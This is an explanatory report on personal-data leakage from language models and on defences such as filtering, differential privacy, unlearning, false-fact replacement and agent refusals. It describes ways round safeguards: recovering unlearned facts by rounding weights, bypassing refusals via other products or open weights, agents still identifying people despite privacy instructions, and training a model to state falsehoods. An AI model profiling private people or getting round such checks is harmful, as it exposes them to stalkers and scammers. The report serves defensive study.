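A sentence like "Ruth keeps the books at Brackwell Plumbing" has no set format that marks it as personal data. To find facts in prose, developers can use a tagger, a model that labels words in categories such as names, places and organisations. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) cite a tagger that found 97% of the names in medical records but only 80% of the care unit numbers. They add that no publicly available tagger recognised a description of somebody's appearance. In *Reconstruction of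 Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), masking missed nearly half of the mentions of locations and some street addresses, and it mistakenly removed quantities of medication that looked like dates of birth.

Masking every name in the training data would break the link between Abbott and her job, so a scammer who started from her name would learn nothing about her from the model. But a model needs names to learn who wrote a book or ran a country. Other details can also identify people. According to Lukas and colleagues, sex, date of birth and postcode together single out between 63% and 87% of the US population.

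Health and criminal records are even harder to filter because their sensitivity depends on their meaning. Japanese law gives such facts special protection, and in June 2023 the country's privacy regulator warned OpenAI to keep them out of its training data. In *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026) tried to build a filter fast enough for training data. They started with 2.61 million Japanese web texts, of which 1.06 million contained a person's name. Two small language models picked out 2,373 likely cases, and a larger one confirmed 1,216, with some corrections by hand. The researchers then used 954 of these texts and nine times as many harmless ones to train faster classifiers for medical history, crime and disability.

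The best classifier scored above 95% on every measure in this collection, but a smaller share of its detections were correct when the team ran it on the wider set of web texts. The rarity of sensitive texts probably explains much of the drop. If a classifier catches 95% of sensitive texts, and 95% of its detections are correct when one text in ten is sensitive, it wrongly flags about 0.56% of harmless texts. With the same error rates, if only one text in 1,000 is sensitive, 100,000 texts will produce 95 correct detections and about 555 false ones. A developer who deleted everything the classifier flagged would lose nearly six harmless texts for each sensitive one, and many of those harmless texts might be general advice about illness or disability.

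Filtering can also affect people whose data it leaves in. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* reports that adding personal data to the training text made a model memorise up to about 7.5 times as much of other people's data, so a filter that removes most personal data before training might also protect some of the people it misses. But the paper also reports that removing some people's data could make the model memorise data about others. A developer who deletes records one request at a time may therefore expose someone who never made a request.

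Pattern filters help most against harassment and do little against spear-phishing or tailored persuasion, which seldom depend on facts with a fixed format.

### Removing repeated text

Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times, so developers also delete repeats (deduplication). One common method removes runs of 50 tokens that exactly match a run elsewhere in the data. If five business directories listed Abbott as the contact for her firm in slightly different layouts, this method might keep all five entries.

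In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) of Imperial College London measured how much such near-copies matter. They generated 100-token passages, altered copies of them in various ways, and continued training four small open models on the results. They then tested how reliably someone could tell from a model's probabilities which passages it had trained on. They repeated the test with different numbers of exact copies so that they could express each near-copy's effect as a fraction of an exact copy's.

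| Change to the copy | Effect, as a fraction of an exact copy |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.70 |

The first two rows give the range across models, and the last two come from GPT-Neo alone.

Near-copies are also common. The team searched SlimPajama, a public training collection whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. Passages with 1,000 exact copies there had, on average, 3,000 near-copies that differed by about a tenth. If each near-copy counts for 0.6 of an exact copy, such a passage has the effect of 2,800 copies. Deleting all but one of the exact copies would reduce that by little more than a third, to about 1,800. This assumes that each near-copy still counts for 0.6 when there are thousands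 of them.

Shilov and colleagues tested whether a model recognised a particular passage, and found that near-copies strengthened memorisation mainly through the words they shared with the original. It made little difference whether the replacement words kept the meaning. *Hubble* tested whether a model could answer a question about a person, and found that models trained on paraphrased biographies did better on questions that gave only a name. The findings seem to conflict because the tests measured different things. A developer who removed every near-copy would still leave pages that state the same fact in different words, and these pages may be the reason a stranger can get the fact by asking about a name.

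Stricter deduplication could remove valuable training data, according to Ntumba (2026) in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, the college's own account of the study. Ntumba also describes people who return to a chatbot every month to update the same tax documents. If the provider trains on those conversations, it may be training on many near-copies of the same documents.

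Deduplication would not help with a fact that appears only once, such as Abbott's line on the staff page. It would help most with contact details that directories copy from one another, so it too protects more against a stalker than against a scammer or a campaigner.

### Differential privacy

Filters have to recognise personal data to remove it. Differential privacy avoids this by limiting the influence of every training record, whatever it contains. In the usual method, the training program calculates how each record alone would change the model's weights, caps the size of that change, averages the changes over a large batch and adds random noise. The model can still learn patterns that thousands of records share, but the noise hides most details that come from a single record.

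The guarantee compares two training sets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one record. *M* is the training procedure and *O* is any set of possible results:

**Pr(*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *O*) + δ**

Adding or removing one record can multiply the chance of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance, δ. The limit also covers anything someone later does with the model, such as asking it a question. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection but require more noise.

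Suppose that a model trained without the staff page would name Abbott's employer in one attempt out of 10,000, by luck. With ε = 2, adding the page can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in 10,000. If the fact appears in more than one record, the factor applies once for each:

| Records that contain the fact | Largest possible increase | Highest chance of naming the employer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 0.07% |
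| 2 | 55 times | 0.5% |
| 4 | 2,981 times | 30% |
| 5 | 22,026 times | No limit |

These are worst-case upper limits, and the real chances would usually be far lower. But they show why protecting individual records doesn't necessarily protect a person. Lukas and colleagues distinguish between the people who supplied the data and the people it describes. If several coworkers email one another about Jane Doe's cancer diagnosis, differential privacy can hide whether any one of them wrote a message, but the model may still learn the diagnosis because it appears in all of their messages.

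Lukas and colleagues tested this with versions of GPT-2. They trained these further on three sets of documents, both with and without differential privacy at ε = 8. They then had each model generate about four million tokens and counted how much of the personal data in the training documents appeared in the output. The table gives the results for a version with 774 million parameters.

| Training documents | Recovered without differential privacy | Recovered with it |
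|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | 23.0% | 3.0% |
| Enron emails | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| Reviews of healthcare providers | 13.6% | 6.5% |

The often-quoted 3% figure comes from the court cases, where the method worked best. For the healthcare reviews, the method only halved the leakage. Details that appeared only once in the training documents sometimes leaked from the ordinary models but never from the protected ones, as the theory suggests. An attacker who already had the document with a name blanked out, plus a list of 100 candidates, picked the right name 70% of the time using the ordinary model trained on court cases and 8% of the time using the protected one. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

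These models are now old and small, and they had differential privacy only in the last stage of training. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in nine billion. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and found none that it continued from memory, even approximately.

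In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that under the guarantee, the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. Even one web page can become several sequences, however. The developers sampled most documents fewer than three times but some up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeat as a separate record. Abbott's single staff page could therefore fall in the second row of the table above, or lower.

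Google found no memorisation in VaultGemma when it tested passages picked without regard to how often they occurred. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) instead tested about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained on similar data without differential privacy. Part of that gap may come from size, since Gemma 2 2B has about twice as many parameters. The result does not contradict Google's, because the differential privacy guarantee was never meant to cover text that recurs so often.

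Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 short prompts that asked for contact details under common first names. Two answers matched real people. The researchers could not check the training data, and they say the matches do not prove memorisation. With such common names, some matches could arise by chance.

Training a model with differential privacy makes it much less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11%, against 40% for Google's ordinary model of the same size. Its developers judged it roughly as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. When it was released in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start, but it was tiny compared with the models behind commercial chatbots.

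Differential privacy also seems to make models state more falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-J, an older open model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles it had not seen before. They then had it write articles on some of the same subjects and checked the claims automatically. On AI topics, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The figure was 32.9% without any training on the new articles, so with ε = 8, the strictest setting, the model seems to have learned almost nothing correct from them. The researchers found that the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, which makes wrong ones more likely.

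An invented detail about Abbott may make a scammer's email less convincing, but it may also defame her, as ChatGPT's invented story defamed Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

Differential privacy could in principle reduce all three harms, because it covers employers and opinions as well as phone numbers. But it best protects facts that appear in only one or two places, and ordinary training on web text seldom memorises those anyway. It would help more if Abbott's employer trained a model on its own payroll emails, since Lukas and colleagues found that models trained without it could leak details that appeared only once in a small collection of that kind. Like a filter, it would not remove what a model has learned about groups.

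### Unlearning and blocked answers

If a finished model gives out Abbott's phone number, the surest remedy is to delete the number from the training data and retrain the model from scratch, but this is too expensive to do for each complaint. Unlearning methods are meant to achieve the same result by adjusting the existing weights. A simple version runs training in reverse, so that each adjustment makes the unwanted text less probable. Most methods also train on a sample of other text, called a retain set, to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge.

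Making a model unlikely to produce one sentence does not necessarily remove the fact in it. The model may have learned Abbott's number from several wordings, and a question in different words may still produce it. Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, review studies in which supposedly forgotten information came back after indirect questions or after further training on part of the deleted material. It can also return when people round the weights to fewer digits, as they routinely do to run a model on a smaller computer. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites the finding about rounding. Rounding probably has this effect because unlearning often changes the weights so little that rounding erases the change.

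A removed fact might also return without anybody trying to recover it. Zhang and Mireshghallah found that training models on unrelated questions made them give out far more Enron addresses. Their experiments did not involve unlearned models, but the results suggest that developers should test a model both just after unlearning and after every later round of training.

Researchers disagree about how much unlearning damages a model's other knowledge. Ha and colleagues argue that models store many facts in overlapping sets of weights, so deleting one fact can harm others. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* describes private facts about different people as largely separate. If that is right, removing one person's address should barely affect what the model knows about anyone else, and personal details should be easier to unlearn than a broad subject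 such as chemistry.

Output suppression stops a model from stating a fact but leaves the fact stored in the model. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, or have a separate program check each answer before the user sees it. This takes little time or money, and it can work well in a hosted service. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini withheld home addresses so consistently that Ha and colleagues could not use addresses to test their own method. But a refusal doesn't show whether the model has stored the address, and someone who bypasses the block may be able to extract it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the checking program.

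Unlearning and suppression also apply only to models that the developer still controls. If an earlier version had open weights, copies of it will still contain the fact, and an attacker can use one of those.

### Replacing a fact with a false one

Ha and colleagues propose a different method, Whiteout, which trains the model to give a false answer instead of the true one. To show why it is needed, they measured how often Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta, gives out personal details. They asked about 28 public figures, including actors, politicians and federal judges, using ten wordings for each detail and telling the model not to search. The model gave a precise birthday every time, a consistent email address 58% of the time and a consistent home address 54% of the time.

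These figures are weaker evidence of leakage than they appear. A model can repeatedly give the same invented address, and the paper describes no check that the email and home addresses in this measurement were real. Famous people's birthdays are already public on Wikipedia, and the measurement does not suggest that Llama 3.2 could produce the address of a private individual, such as a bookkeeper with one line on a staff page.

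To use Whiteout, the developer first picks a false value, such as a street address that an address checker confirms does not exist. The model itself then writes about ten varied sentences that state this value as true, and the developer trains the model on them in the ordinary way. As the false address becomes more probable, the true one becomes less so.

The team tested this on birthdays, email addresses and home addresses for 21 public figures and 29 invented people. Because the models did not reliably know many of these details, the researchers first trained four of the models on most of them. Whiteout then stopped every disclosure in all seven models tested, including GPT-4o-mini, for about 14 cents per fact. The models' scores on reasoning tests hardly changed, even when the researchers protected 500 facts at once. Ten sentences were enough to replace a fact a model had learned from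 up to 1,000 examples, and 100 were enough for one learned from 10,000 examples.

In tests on three of the models, the true facts also stayed hidden when the researchers asked about them indirectly, rounded the weights, or retrained the model on four of the five facts they had replaced. They did not report testing the kind of reinforcement learning that recovered the Enron addresses.

Ha and colleagues compared Whiteout with two unlearning methods and with training the model to refuse. All three alternatives also stopped the disclosures, but they severely damaged the model. Llama 3.2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 0.71 to between 0.02 and 0.53, while Whiteout left it at 0.71. However, the researchers ran the alternatives without retain sets, because Whiteout does not need one, and they acknowledge that such sets can preserve more of a model's ability. They also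 configured the alternatives to prioritize protection. The comparison shows that Whiteout is simpler to use, but not that unlearning at its best would do this much damage.

Whiteout would mainly help against stalkers, since it covers home and email addresses but has not been tried on employers or colleagues. A stalker who trusted the model would travel to an address that doesn't exist. But the researchers assume that the true address can no longer be found on the web or in public records. They also don't consider attackers who know about the person's connections. If Abbott's husband has not made his own request, a stalker could ask the model for his address and find her there.

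Anyone able to train a model could also use this method to spread false information about Abbott. Five sentences were enough to make two of the models give a false address for the White House. Ha and colleagues therefore want providers to verify who is making a request and to screen the data people use for training.

### The right to erasure

People in the EU can already ask for their personal data to be erased. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that they could have search engines remove certain results for their names, and Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) later made erasure a legal right. An organisation normally has one month to act on a request. According to Staufer, Google receives requests to remove about 47,000 web addresses a month, and 84% of them come from private individuals. It approves 48% to 97% of requests in sensitive categories such as home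 addresses, crime and sexual orientation, but at most about a third in categories such as professional information.

A search engine can comply with a deletion request by removing an entry from its index. A language model has no such entry to remove, because training spreads what it learns about a person across millions or billions of weights. Lawyers and regulators therefore disagree about whether the weights count as personal data.

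Staufer summarises two positions on whether models contain personal data. The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark have argued that models learn statistical relationships between tokens and do not store personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, was more cautious in its December 2024 opinion, writing that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". Under the opinion, a developer who wants to call a model anonymous has to assess whether somebody could extract personal data from it by means reasonably likely to be used.

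Developers tend to favour the view that a model is not a database of people. A footnote in the VaultGemma report says that a model does not contain a copy of its training data, but memorises attributes of the data, which in certain cases allow it to generate the same text again. Stout's *LLMs Are Not Databases* makes a similar argument.

This is largely right as a description of how models work, and it explains why nobody can simply look up Abbott's record and delete it. But it doesn't settle whether a model can disclose her phone number. If a stranger can get the number by asking, how the weights store it makes no difference to her. The Board's test is more useful because it depends on what people can extract, and the result may differ from one person to the next. Judging by extraction studies, a large model may well fail that test for some Enron employees and pass it for someone who is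 mentioned once on the web.

Unlearning methods need a list of facts to forget, so a developer must first find out what the model has memorised. Staufer's WikiMem can produce this list for one person by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to true and false values. It covers 243 kinds of fact, from occupation to blood type. In tests on 15 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, memorisation was greater in larger models and for people with a larger presence on the web.

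To find out whether the model had her true details, Abbott would have to supply them to use the method. The list could also include facts that the model had only guessed from her name, and unlearning those would achieve little.

Whiteout may create a different legal problem, because a developer who used it would deliberately make its model state something false about a person. The GDPR also gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and noyb relied on the regulation's accuracy requirement in its complaint over the story ChatGPT invented about Holmen. Abbott's consent might resolve this, but the problem wouldn't arise if the model simply refused to answer.

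### Whether less leakage means less manipulation

All of these tests measure leakage, such as how often a model repeats a passage, gives out an address, or shows signs of having trained on a text. None of them tested whether removing personal data from a model makes the messages it writes less likely to get people to click a link, to change their minds or to harm them.

A direct trial on people like Abbott would be almost impossible, because the expected effect is so small. The illustrative estimate for the German phishing trial was a fall of about 0.02 percentage points in the click rate. For a good chance (80%) of detecting a difference *d* between two groups with a click rate near *p*, a trial needs roughly this many people in each:

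***n* = 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²**

With *p* at 7% and *d* at 0.02 points, the answer is about 26 million people per group.

A smaller trial could measure the largest benefit that removal might have. Researchers could recruit volunteers, train a useful fact about each one into a model, and remove those facts from a copy. Each version would write harmless imitation phishing emails to a separate group of volunteers. If the facts raised the click rate by 4.5 percentage points, as personalisation did in the German trial, about 600 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. A third group could receive emails from the copy with web search switched on, which would show how much removal still helps when an attacker can look the facts up.

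## Limits on search tools, agents and public sources

Filtering and unlearning lower the chance that a model's weights supply a usable fact (*w*), but an attacker is much more likely to get facts about a private individual by searching than from the weights. Developers can limit what a chatbot or agent will look up, and publishers can take facts off the web. Both measures aim to lower the chance that retrieval supplies a fact (*r*).

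In the German phishing trial, a perfect filter on the weights would have lowered the click rate by an estimated 0.02 percentage points, if the model had memorised a usable fact about 1% of people. A perfect block on retrieval would have done far more. Multiplying the gain from personalisation (4.5 points) by the share of employees about whom a search found something (52%) and the chance that the weights lacked the fact (99%) gives:

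Perfect block on retrieval: 4.5 × 0.52 × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 2.3 points

On these numbers, stopping one in a hundred successful searches would help about as much as a perfect filter. But the 1% figure is only an assumption, and there is no perfect way to block retrieval.

### Refusals with and without search

Chen and colleagues asked models to profile 30 consenting researchers and also recorded how often each model refused. The table's last column gives the results for the team's own agent, IcebergExplorer. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

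| Model | No search | Search | Search and reasoning | Deep research | IcebergExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | – | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | – | 30% |
| DeepSeek (V3, or R1 for reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Three of the models refused most requests when they couldn't search but refused none when they could. Developers may have trained them not to recite personal details from memory, the kind of leak researchers have studied most, but paid less attention to details on a page the model has just opened.

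But without search, models may have refused some requests because they had no information about the doctoral student, rather than to protect privacy. The refusal rate does not distinguish between these reasons. The switch from programming interfaces to websites may also have affected the refusals.

Gemini's results suggest that refusals depend heavily on the product a model is used in. Its deep research mode refused all 30 requests, while its ordinary search mode refused none. Google can evidently block such requests in one product, but an attacker can use another that answers them.

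Refusals also seem to depend on which facts the user wants. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined to give home addresses in Futurism's test, whereas Chen and colleagues asked for general profiles, which are mostly career facts. If developers have focused on protecting addresses, refusals protect Ruth Abbott better from a stalker than from the man who emailed her about payroll.

The team also asked the AI assistants on 11 platforms to profile randomly chosen users. Eight complied directly, Weibo's did so indirectly, and WeChat's and Reddit's declined. When the team reported the problem to the platforms whose assistants had produced profiles, five replied, and only the workplace app Feishu indicated that it planned to act.

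### Which requests to refuse

Company policies give only partial guidance on such requests. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a set of rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use the models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. That would cover a campaigner who tried to manipulate Abbott. OpenAI also promises to protect people's privacy "in their interactions with AI", but Abbott isn't interacting with the model when a stranger asks about her.

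When OpenAI announced an update to these rules, it wrote that a model should never give detailed instructions for violating personal privacy, but it also stressed people's freedom to explore any subject. Neither statement settles whether ChatGPT should tell a stranger where a bookkeeper works. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the rules as partly a target for future behaviour, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI's models do now.

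Refusing every question about private individuals would block many legitimate ones. A journalist may need to check that a source is who he claims to be, and a tenant may want to know whether a landlord has a record of withholding deposits. Abbott herself might want to check whether the man who emailed her really works for the payroll provider. A model usually cannot verify why somebody is asking, and a tenant's request may look the same as a stalker's.

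A developer could instead have a model refuse based on the type of fact. Chen and colleagues asked 60 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how invasive it would be for a stranger to collect various facts about them. Location scored 6.9 and contact details 6.8, compared with 4.5 for employers and schools and 3.1 for accomplishments. A model that withheld addresses and phone numbers but discussed careers would fit these preferences and hinder stalkers, but it would still give a scammer the name of a target's employer.

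The researchers recruited these participants through academic networks, and people outside universities may be less used to having their career details public. The participants also disagreed sharply about whether profiling someone from public information invades their privacy.

### Telling an agent to protect privacy

Wen and Li tested whether a privacy instruction would stop models from naming the people behind their invented interviews. They used 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 model configurations had already identified the person. Because of this selection, the average rate of correct identification was high, at 75.1%. It fell to 21.6% when they added an instruction not to identify anyone.

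The effect varied greatly between models. The last column shows how often the person's name appeared in the search results despite the instruction.

| Model | Correct without instruction | Correct with instruction | Name in search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (high reasoning) | 95.1% | 0.0% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 0.0% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% | 67% |
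| GPT-5 Mini (minimal reasoning) | 61.5% | 58.0% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% | 57% |

Llama 4 Maverick's small rise could easily be chance, but the instruction clearly did not restrain it.

Models named nobody in 989 of 1,716 attempts, but in 37% of those the search had already returned the person's name. In 58%, the answer still described the person in detail. One model replaced the name with a privacy notice, but described the person as a research fellow in biochemical engineering and named two institutions where they worked. A reader could probably find the name with a quick search.

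GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored zero, but Terra usually returned an empty answer while Gemini nearly always described the evidence, so they did not protect people equally well. Wen and Li therefore recommend checking what an agent retrieves as well as what it tells the user. The instruction did reduce how often the person's name appeared in search results, from 76.6% of attempts to 43.8%.

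Anyone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model can leave out the instruction. Limits on search also don't affect what a model has memorized. Wen and Li estimate that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash would still make about half of their successful identifications if retrieval were blocked. Measures applied to the weights could therefore give people with public careers, like those in their sample, protection that search limits cannot. This matters less for Abbott, whose details a model is unlikely to have memorized.

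### Editing a text before publication

An organisation that publishes anonymous interviews can also remove clues before any agent reads them. Wen and Li tried several ways of doing this on the same 143 interviews.

| Change to the interviews | Average share identified | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 0% |
| Names and other standard identifiers masked | 62.0% | 0.42% |
| Identifiers masked and text paraphrased | 45.9% | 1.50% |
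| Revealing phrases removed | 35.1% | 2.64% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 34.2% | 0.85% |

Masking identifiers is common practice, but Wen and Li report that Kimi K3 by itself still identified 85.3% of the people. The share for all the models together may be higher. The interviews contained few names to mask. Ordinary details, such as a job, a project and a period of time, gave people away because together they fitted only one person. If Abbott gave an anonymous interview as the bookkeeper at her town's only plumbing supplier, masking names would not hide her.

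Removing revealing phrases worked better. To find them, the researchers trained a small model on records of how the larger models had searched and reasoned. After this training, it marked 2.66% of the text as risky, down from 8.22%, and its choices agreed much more closely with those of a larger model that had seen the attack records.

Replacing true details with false ones stopped every model from identifying the interviewee in 44 of the 143 interviews. In others, some models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details also make an interview less useful for research. If they lead a model to somebody else, as Wen and Li warn, the harm falls on that person instead.

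### Defences against a profiling agent

Chen and colleagues tested defences against their own agent, which starts from a name instead of an anonymous text. One defence, intended for developers, was a standing instruction not to profile private individuals or infer sensitive facts about them. Three of the four models tested never refused. The fourth, GPT-4o, refused or returned unusable output in about 7% of the reasoning steps and in none of the other steps.

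This result may make the instruction look weaker than it is. The instruction covered private individuals and sensitive matters such as health, beliefs and home location, but much of what the agent collects is about accomplishments and careers. A model could, for example, extract a researcher's publications without breaking the rule. Still, the near-total failure suggests that attaching an instruction to each request is not enough. The researchers propose limits on how fast anyone can make requests and filters that recognise repeated rounds of profiling, but they tested neither.

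For individuals, they tested adding text to a personal web page to distract the agent or feed it false facts. These defences worked in at most 0.23% of attempts. Some volunteers responded to their audits by stopping posting on the riskiest platforms and breaking the links between their accounts.

Publishers have more control because they decide what goes online. Chen and colleagues suggest that they stop linking people's profiles automatically, use initials in award announcements where possible, and strip hidden data from files. Of 49 images the agent collected, 7 still contained hidden data, which could include the photographer's name, the camera model and the location. Of 49 PDF documents, 15 revealed the author and the software used to make the file.

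The researchers did not test whether these changes reduce profiling, but some benefits are easy to predict. If the Chinese universities had used initials in their articles, a search for a student's name would probably not have found those articles. Abbott's employer could replace her name on its website with "Accounts" and a shared email address, so that customers could still reach her but a scammer would have to find her name elsewhere.

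### Data brokers and California's deletion platform

Data brokers are a likely source of the home addresses that Grok gave out. According to Mondaq's *Is Your Business a Data Broker?* (2026), four US states have laws on data brokers, but only California lets residents use a single request to have every registered broker delete their data. Its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) opened to the public in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August.

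Californians already had a right to deletion, but they had to contact each broker separately, and few did. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* reports that about a quarter of some 570 registered brokers had received no deletion requests. DROP has made requests much easier. According to the *DROP FAQ* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator, more than 550,000 people had signed up by early October, still only about 1.4% of California's population.

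CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that DROP takes details a resident enters, such as a name, email address and phone number, and turns them into scrambled codes. The same details always produce the same code, so brokers can scramble their own records in the same way and look for matches without receiving the original details. A broker that finds a match must delete all the information about that person except what the law lets it keep. If it collects the information again, it must delete it again.

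Brokers must currently process requests every 45 days, but Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California's Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow* reports that a new law shortens this to 30. If the details match several people, a broker can keep the data but must stop selling or sharing it. A broker that knows Abbott only by an old email address may not find her if she doesn't enter that address.

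CalPrivacy reports that 99% of users had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% had data deleted by 100 or more. These figures rely on brokers' own reports. The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked readers to help its journalists test whether brokers comply. The number of deletions also doesn't show how much information remains for sale, and a stalker needs only one broker that still has the right address.

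The regulator has some power to enforce the rules. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that brokers have been registering false information, which can cost them $200 a day. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* describes a Virginia company that agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late, or 182 days at that rate. But brokers that never register are harder to reach, and criminals who sell stolen data will ignore the system.

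The law also exempts publicly available information, such as facts from public records, so a people-search site might be able to keep a home address it copied from a property register. DROP would not remove Abbott's name from her employer's website either, because she gave the firm her details directly. The platform may make a stalker's search harder, but it will do little to stop a scammer from using facts on a staff page.

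Broker data can also end up in models. California requires data brokers to disclose whether they have shared data with developers of generative AI in the past year, but the disclosure doesn't show whether a developer trained a model on the data. If one did, the model's weights could contain facts that no ordinary web search would find, which would make filtering especially valuable. Deleting a broker's record prevents later sales to developers, but it doesn't affect models already trained on it.

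### Search delisting and deletion at the source

People in the EU whose details appear on a page they cannot get taken down can apply to have it delisted from search results. According to Staufer, applicants have to list each web address, prove their identity and show that the page appears in a search for their name.

Nearly half of the requests fall into categories that Google usually rejects, including professional information. A request to delist Abbott's staff page would probably fall into one of these categories, so she might do better to ask her employer to change the page. Google more often approves requests about home addresses, so delisting is more useful against stalkers than against scammers.

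Delisting removes a page from Google's results for a person's name but leaves the page online. Other searches may still find it, and so may an agent that uses a different search service. Wen and Li's agents, for example, searched through Tavily, which a request to Google would not affect. A company that collects web pages to train a model can also still copy the page.

Deleting the page itself gives broader protection. Once search services have updated their records, people and agents can no longer find the fact there, and developers who later collect web pages will not pick it up. Deletion therefore lowers both *r* and the *w* of future models, without anyone having to recognise the fact as personal data or train a model to refuse questions about it.

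Removing a page from a website does not affect copies that others already hold. Web archives and mirror sites may preserve the old page, and a scammer may have saved it or bought the same details in a leaked file. Each copy needs a separate removal request, and the person may not know that the copy exists. AI developers may also have copied the page into a training dataset that they will use again.

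Chen and colleagues describe a dispute in China over an AI service that gave out a user's social media ID after the original post had disappeared. Some in the industry called this a by-product of searching public data and asked for tolerance while the technology matured. Several lawyers replied that deletion changes the status of the information, and that keeping someone's contact details afterwards may be illegal.

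Downloaded copies of open-weight models are the hardest to deal with because nobody can recall them. Some stored facts become less useful over time as people move house and change jobs. If Abbott left the plumbing supplier, a scammer relying on an old model might name the wrong employer and make her suspicious, though her date of birth would still be correct.
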